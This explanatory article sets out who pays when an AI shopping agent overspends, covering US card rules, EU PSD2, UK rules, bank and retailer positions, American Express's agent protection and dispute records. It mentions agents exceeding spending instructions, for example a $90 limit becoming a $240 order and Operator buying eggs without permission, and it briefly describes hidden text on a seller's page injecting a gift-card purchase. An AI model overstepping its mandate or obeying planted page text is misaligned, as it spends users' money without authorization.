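Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, note that a misread instruction, a hijacked agent and a criminal's agent posing as a real one may look alike early in a dispute. Prompt injection is especially awkward because nobody has stolen a password and the order comes from the household's own agent. If hidden text on a seller's page makes the agent add $150 of gift cards, the household would call this fraud, but the bank could reply that the agent exceeded its instructions.

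### Paying with a US credit card

Federal law limits what a cardholder owes for "unauthorized use" to $50. GovInfo's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014) defines this as use by someone else without actual, implied or apparent authority that doesn't benefit the cardholder. A thief who takes over the agent fits this definition. Nolo's *Your Liability for Unauthorized Credit and Debit Card Charges* adds that the cardholder owes nothing if the thief stole only the card number. Under the statute reproduced by OpenJurist, an issuer that sues for the money has to prove its case.

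The agent that exceeded its instructions is harder to classify. Actual authority is what the cardholder permitted, here $90. Apparent authority is what the seller could reasonably believe the cardholder permitted, based on the cardholder's conduct, and the supermarket saw the customer's own account, saved card and usual address. In Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems (1991), a pilot had permission to use a company's fuel card for some flights and used it for others. A federal appeals court held the company liable for about $89,000 because letting him have the card made him look authorized to the sellers.

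A signed mandate might change the result. A shop that had received a record with a $90 limit could hardly claim it believed the agent was authorized to spend $240. The limit would then help the household even if the software meant to enforce it failed. No court seems to have tested this argument, and it is weaker if the household eats the food, because the household has then benefited from the purchase.

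The cardholder can also use the billing-error procedure in Regulation Z, the federal rule on consumer credit. It covers wrong amounts, goods the customer didn't accept and goods the shop didn't deliver as agreed. The procedure works well when the shop makes the mistake, for example by charging $240 for a $90 basket, but less well when the shop delivered exactly what the agent ordered. In that case, a household that refuses the bags at the door can still argue that it never accepted them.

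The cardholder's written notice must reach the issuer within 60 days after the issuer sent the first statement showing the charge. For a statement sent on 31 March, the deadline is 30 May. Nolo warns that the letter must go to the issuer's address for disputes, which differs from the address for payments. The issuer must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and finish its investigation within two billing cycles or 90 days, whichever is shorter. Meanwhile, the cardholder may withhold the disputed amount.

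A separate right lets the cardholder raise a complaint about the shop against the card issuer. The purchase must exceed $50, the shop must generally be in the same state or within 100 miles of the cardholder's address, and the cardholder must first try to settle the matter with the shop. The right covers only the part of the purchase the cardholder hasn't yet paid off, so an agent that pays the card bill in full every month could end it. The household can preserve it by telling the agent straight away to leave the disputed $240 out of the next card payment.

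### Paying with a US debit card

Debit cards and electronic payments from a bank account fall under Regulation E, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. Under the text on eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, a transfer is unauthorized if a person other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit. This definition doesn't mention apparent authority, which seems to help the household because the agent had actual authority for only $90.

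An exception removes most of that advantage. It applies when the consumer gave the person making the transfer the "access device", meaning the card, code or other means of reaching the account. The CFPB's official *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* gives the example of a relative or colleague who goes beyond what the consumer allowed. The consumer bears the whole loss until they tell the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

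Because of that condition, a household that stops using an agent should message the bank as well as disconnect the agent in its own app, since disconnecting it doesn't notify the bank. The household should also keep a copy of the message.

If a stranger takes over the agent, the household's liability depends on how fast it reports the theft:

| When the household tells the bank | The most it owes |
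|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that the card or code is lost or stolen | $50 |
| Later than that | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent the statement with the first unauthorized transfer | In addition, all later transfers that an earlier report would have prevented |

The two business days run from when the household learns of the theft. In an example from Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, a thief steals a card on Monday and spends $35 on Tuesday. The consumer learns of the theft on Wednesday and reports it on Friday, in time for the $50 limit.

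The household's liability also depends on when the thief makes the purchases. In a CFPB example, a consumer learns of a theft on Monday but doesn't report it until Friday. The consumer is liable for at most $50 of the losses up to midnight on Wednesday and for all later losses, up to $500 in total. A $240 grocery order by the thief would therefore cost this household $50 if placed on Tuesday but $240 if placed on Thursday.

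The $50 and $500 tiers apply only to a lost or stolen access device. If a thief copied the card number while the card stayed at home, the household owes nothing as long as it reports the transfer within 60 days of the statement. A stolen password to the agent's account may or may not count as a stolen access device. If the household leaves its statements unread while a thief orders $240 of food every week, and reports it ten weeks after the 60 days end, it could owe $2,400 for those ten weeks alone.

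With a debit card, the money has also already left the account. The bank normally has 10 business days to investigate. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures and Consumer Liability Limits for Unauthorized Electronic Fund Transfers*, it can take up to 45 days if it provisionally returns the money, though it may hold back up to $50. For debit-card purchases, the extended limit is 90 days. Waiting two weeks for $240 could leave a household on a tight budget unable to pay another bill.

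### Whether an AI agent is a "person"

The exception for lent cards applies to a "person", which the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines as a natural person or an organization, including a corporation. Software is neither, so a household might conclude that the exception can't apply to its agent and that the bank owes the household a refund.

However, the definition of an unauthorized transfer also requires that a "person other than the consumer" made it. If the agent is a tool, the household made the transfer itself, like somebody who sets up a standing order for the wrong amount. Alternatively, the person could be the company that runs the agent. A corporation counts as a person under the definition, but the household gave that company access, so the exception applies after all. Under both readings, the household has to bear the $240.

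The household can still make two arguments, though neither is established law. The stronger is probably that it never gave the AI company general access to its account. If it supplied only a payment token for one purchase of up to $90, it can say that nobody received the means to spend $240. It can also argue that the AI company differs from the relative in the CFPB's example because the company sells a service and controls how the software behaves.

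Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-verification company Nametag, says in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* that banks treat an authorized agent's purchases as the customer's responsibility. But lawyers writing on Mondaq think that if an agent buys running shoes that are within budget but that the customer would never have chosen, responsibility may depend on the payment method, the authority delegated and the facts. No court or regulator appears to have settled the matter.

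A household may be able to claim from a wallet provider as well as its bank. Regulation E's definition of a financial institution includes a business that issues an access device and agrees to provide electronic transfers, even if it doesn't hold the account. A provider that issues its own payment credentials to agents might qualify, depending on how the wallet works and what the provider agrees to do.

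### The contract with the shop

Even if the bank refunds a payment, the household may still owe the shop for the groceries. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, nobody can reject a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every state except New York has adopted, lets electronic agents form a contract even if no individual reviewed the terms.

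The household therefore can't avoid responsibility for the $240 order just by showing that nobody at home saw it. It has a much better argument if a thief placed the order, because the thief's act isn't attributable to the household. The model law's official commentary describes an electronic agent as a tool and makes the user responsible for the results, which suggests that the household is responsible even if the agent exceeded its instructions. But the same commentary, written in 1999, anticipated software that acts autonomously, which arguably includes modern shopping agents, and left room for courts to adapt the definition.

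The model law also lets an individual undo certain mistakes made while dealing with a shop's automated system. This applies only if the system gave no chance to correct the mistake and the individual acts promptly, returns the goods and has not benefited from them. The rule was meant for someone who types 11 instead of 1. It fits an agent's mistake poorly, and most supermarket checkouts have a page for correcting the order anyway.

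### Paying from a European account

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The bank must generally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day after learning of it, unless it has good reason to suspect the customer of fraud. The customer must report the payment without undue delay, and within 13 months at the latest.

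If a stranger took over the agent, the customer bears at most €50, or nothing if they couldn't have noticed the takeover before the payment. But a grossly negligent customer can lose the full €240. Giving an agent the bank password and letting it read one-time codes may count as gross negligence, especially if the bank's terms forbid sharing them. A token issued for the agent avoids this risk.

For most online payments, the bank must also apply strong customer authentication. The customer proves their identity with two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). The resulting code is tied to the amount and the payee, so a fingerprint given for €90 at one supermarket doesn't authenticate a €240 payment.

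The agent could still spend €240 if an exemption applied. Banks may skip strong authentication for trusted payees, for example, or for online payments they rate as low-risk. If the bank didn't require it, the customer bears no loss from an unauthorized payment unless they acted fraudulently. The bank must also prove that the payment was properly authenticated and recorded, and a record that somebody used the card isn't necessarily enough to prove consent.

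This gives a European household a better argument than an American household has, because it can say that it consented only to €90. The bank can answer that the household chose an agent to consent on its behalf, and that national agency law treats the agent's act as the household's own. The directive doesn't mention AI agents, so the outcome could differ between countries.

A second refund right applies to standing instructions that don't fix the amount. Suppose the household lets a supermarket charge its card after each delivery, usually about €90. If the supermarket charges €240 one week, the household can request a full refund within eight weeks because the charge exceeded what it could reasonably expect from its past spending. The bank then has ten business days to pay or explain its refusal. This right doesn't apply if the agent authorized exactly €240 at checkout.

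If an agent follows its instructions but makes a bad choice, the household has to resolve it with the shop. EU consumers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days unless it is food that spoils quickly, so they could return washing powder but not cheese.

British rules are nearly the same, except that the customer bears at most £35 of the loss after a theft. UK credit card issuers are also jointly responsible when a shop breaks its contract, but only for an item that costs more than £100, so a £240 grocery order made up of cheap items doesn't qualify. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into sending a transfer, for example by a forged bill, up to £85,000. The scheme is designed for cases where a fraudster deceived a person, so a claim may be harder to make if only the agent read the bill.

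EU lawmakers reached a provisional agreement on a successor to PSD2 in November 2025, but its rules apply only after a transition period, so PSD2 still governs payments in late 2026. In the UK, payment and dispute rules "largely assume that a person is making and authorising the purchase", according to Laurence Booth, head of the payments group Trust Payments. He told ABC Money that banks, card networks and merchants will need a shared way to record what the customer requested (*Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked*, 2026).

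### What banks and shops say

On 22 September 2026, six banks, including NatWest and Bank of America, published principles for purchases by AI agents. The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn*, a Reuters report, says the banks want companies to disclose when an agent takes part in a transaction and to be more open about how agents make decisions. They worry that agents will type card details directly into websites or steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection.

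They are more specific about disputes. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that they call the allocation of liability "unclear and inefficient" and object that dispute processes leave out some of the companies involved. In a card dispute, the customer's bank deals with the shop's bank. Neither bank wrote the software that turned $90 into $240, and the company that did may never hear of the complaint.

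Banks earn money from card payments, so rules against weaker payment methods would protect their business as well as their customers. The rule for lent cards already lets US banks refuse many claims that an agent overspent. Still, the banks have a point about the missing company, because a bank can't judge whether an agent broke its instructions if it never sees them.

PYMNTS reports that retailers such as Target treat an agent's choices as the customer's own. A supermarket can argue that it delivered what the order specified and could not see a spending limit kept in someone else's app. If blaming the agent were enough to get a refund, a dishonest customer could order $240 of food, eat it and claim the money back.

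This argument is strong if the shop didn't know about the limit, but weaker if the shop received the limit and ignored it, or if it invites agents to its checkout and profits from their orders. A shop could also ask for confirmation when an order is nearly three times the customer's usual amount. Retailers have commercial reasons to be generous, and Walmart says its returns policy covers agents' mistakes. For a $240 order, asking the shop is usually quicker than taking legal action.

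### Whether the AI company should pay

A New York enforcement attorney proposed instead that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. The attorney was speaking in November 2026 at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a bank-owned payments company (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026).

There is a good economic case for making the provider bear the losses from an agent's mistakes. The provider can test the agent, correct it and spread the cost of rare mistakes over all its customers, while a household can do none of these things. When Operator bought eggs without permission, OpenAI acknowledged that the agent had made a mistake. More careful wording of the instruction would not have fixed the missing confirmation.

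AI companies can reply that they don't know what a customer privately wanted. If they had to pay for every disappointing purchase, they would probably charge more or make agents ask about everything. That objection is reasonable when the instruction is "something really nice", but very weak when it is "no more than $90", which software can check.

Providers can also point to their contracts. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) quotes one provider's commercial terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Those terms are for businesses, so they don't show what a household has agreed to. In *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers*, Hill (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney warned that terms of service might not fully protect agent makers sued over mishandled funds. The attorney named product liability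 as one possible basis for a claim.

A household would struggle to recover money for an agent's mistaken grocery order through a product liability claim. Most US states limit these claims to injury or damage to property other than the product itself, and exclude purely financial losses. Courts also disagree about when software is a product. Even a household with a winning argument would be unlikely to hire a lawyer over $150, so the threat of lawsuits matters mainly when the same fault affects many customers or a regulator takes up the case.

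New York may be the first to introduce new rules. *NY Probes Risks Of Agentic AI Use In Consumer Finance* (Hill, 2026) reports that the state's banking regulator opened an exploratory inquiry into agents in consumer finance on 3 December and may seek new safeguards. Two US senators announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in October, but it deals with agents that hack computer systems and wouldn't help with an oversized grocery order.

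It might be fair to assign the loss to whoever knew about the $90 limit and could have enforced it. If the shop or the wallet received the limit and still allowed the payment, that company should pay. If only the agent had the limit, the agent's provider should pay. If the account holder never told anyone the limit, the household should pay, though it might recover some of the money under the shop's returns policy. Existing law doesn't follow this scheme consistently. The scheme would give companies a reason to check the limits they receive, but it would also give some a reason to avoid receiving them, so the rule would have to require shops and wallets to accept limits in a standard form.

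### American Express's promise to cover agents' mistakes

American Express has gone further than other companies by promising to pay for some errors itself. It announced Agent Purchase Protection in April 2026. The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* set several conditions:

- The customer must use a US credit card issued by American Express.
- The agent must be registered with the company and connected to its developer kit.
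- American Express must receive a record of the purchase that the customer approved, and the actual purchase must differ from it.
- The customer must first try to return the goods where possible.

The cover would include the full price and other reasonable charges resulting directly from the error. If the approved record said "FreshMart, at most $90", the household could recover the $240 after trying to return the food. If the record said "something really nice", the household might get nothing, because the company gives "really nice" and "best" as examples of intent too subjective to verify.

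American Express would treat a payment by a hijacked agent as fraud, so ordinary fraud protection would apply instead of this cover, according to Mușat (2026), in *American Express's ACE Developer Kit*. For genuine agent errors, the company says it will also protect shops from having the payment reversed. American Express then bears the loss, unless it recovers the money from the agent's developer.

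The customer approves a seller and a maximum budget, and the system checks the purchase against them before and during payment. A $240 order that exceeds the budget should therefore fail at the checkout, so claims over such orders should be rare. The cover would be more useful for mistakes within the budget, such as buying twelve large yoghurts when the record says small ones, but American Express was still developing the part of the system that sends it details of the cart.

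Kiplinger recommended American Express in November as the only card company with protection against mistaken AI purchases. But the company's terms describe the protection as coming "in the future", and ABC Money reported in October that American Express's system for recording customers' instructions had no live integrations. American Express can also change the terms at any time. Before relying on the protection, a household should confirm that it has started and that the household's agent is on the list of covered agents.

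### The records that decide a dispute

Whoever ends up paying, somebody has to show which of the three causes was behind the $240 order. Five records do most of the work:

| Record | What it can show | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Whether the account holder set $90 as a limit | Household, AI provider |
| Limits in force | Whether a bank or wallet should have stopped the payment | Bank, wallet |
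| Approvals | Whether somebody accepted $240, and what the screen displayed | AI provider, wallet |
| Terms accepted | Rules on returns, cancellations and substitutions | Shop, sometimes the agent |
| Receipt and delivery record | What the shop charged, and where the goods went | Shop, household |

The delivery address is often the quickest way to identify a thief, although a thief could also send goods to the household's address and take them from the porch. A list of recent logins to the agent's account can also help identify a thief. To show that the agent exceeded its instructions, the household needs their exact wording and date. A screenshot taken before the dispute is more convincing than what someone remembers afterwards.

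Records can also defeat the household's claim. If somebody tapped "yes" on a request that clearly showed $240, the earlier $90 limit does little to help the claim. If the screen showed only "Approve your weekly shop?", the household still has a good argument, but it needs a copy of that screen. The lawyers' article on Mondaq advises companies to make sure they can preserve such records, authenticate them and link them to one transaction. A household has less influence over what companies keep, so it should download what it can as soon as a problem appears.

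Of all the records of an agent's purchase, the terms are the one a household is least likely to have. An agent can accept a no-refund clause or a twelve-month minimum term in a fraction of a second. The Legal Context Protocol is an open standard meant to record which terms the shop offered and what the agent agreed to. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026) presents it as an addition to payment systems, which record what somebody paid but not the terms or how to resolve a dispute. Google, IBM and the furniture retailer Wayfair are among the founding contributors.

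PYMNTS reports that the protocol also halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. That could prevent a dispute, for instance when a new shop wants the household to accept a long contract. However, the launch announcement is mainly about trade between businesses, and the association makes its money from resolving disputes. A reliable record of accepted terms would also help a shop enforce a no-refund clause against the household. The protocol will matter for groceries only if supermarkets and consumer agents adopt it.

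When the household complains, it should describe the purchase accurately, as ConsumerAffairs advises. "I didn't make this payment" is misleading if the household's agent made it, and the bank may reject the claim once it sees the login record. A better letter would say: "My shopping agent had permission to spend up to $90 at FreshMart. On 3 March it spent $240. I did not approve the higher amount, and that same day I asked the shop to take the goods back." The household should attach its instruction to the agent, the approval screen and the receipt, and send a copy to the AI company.
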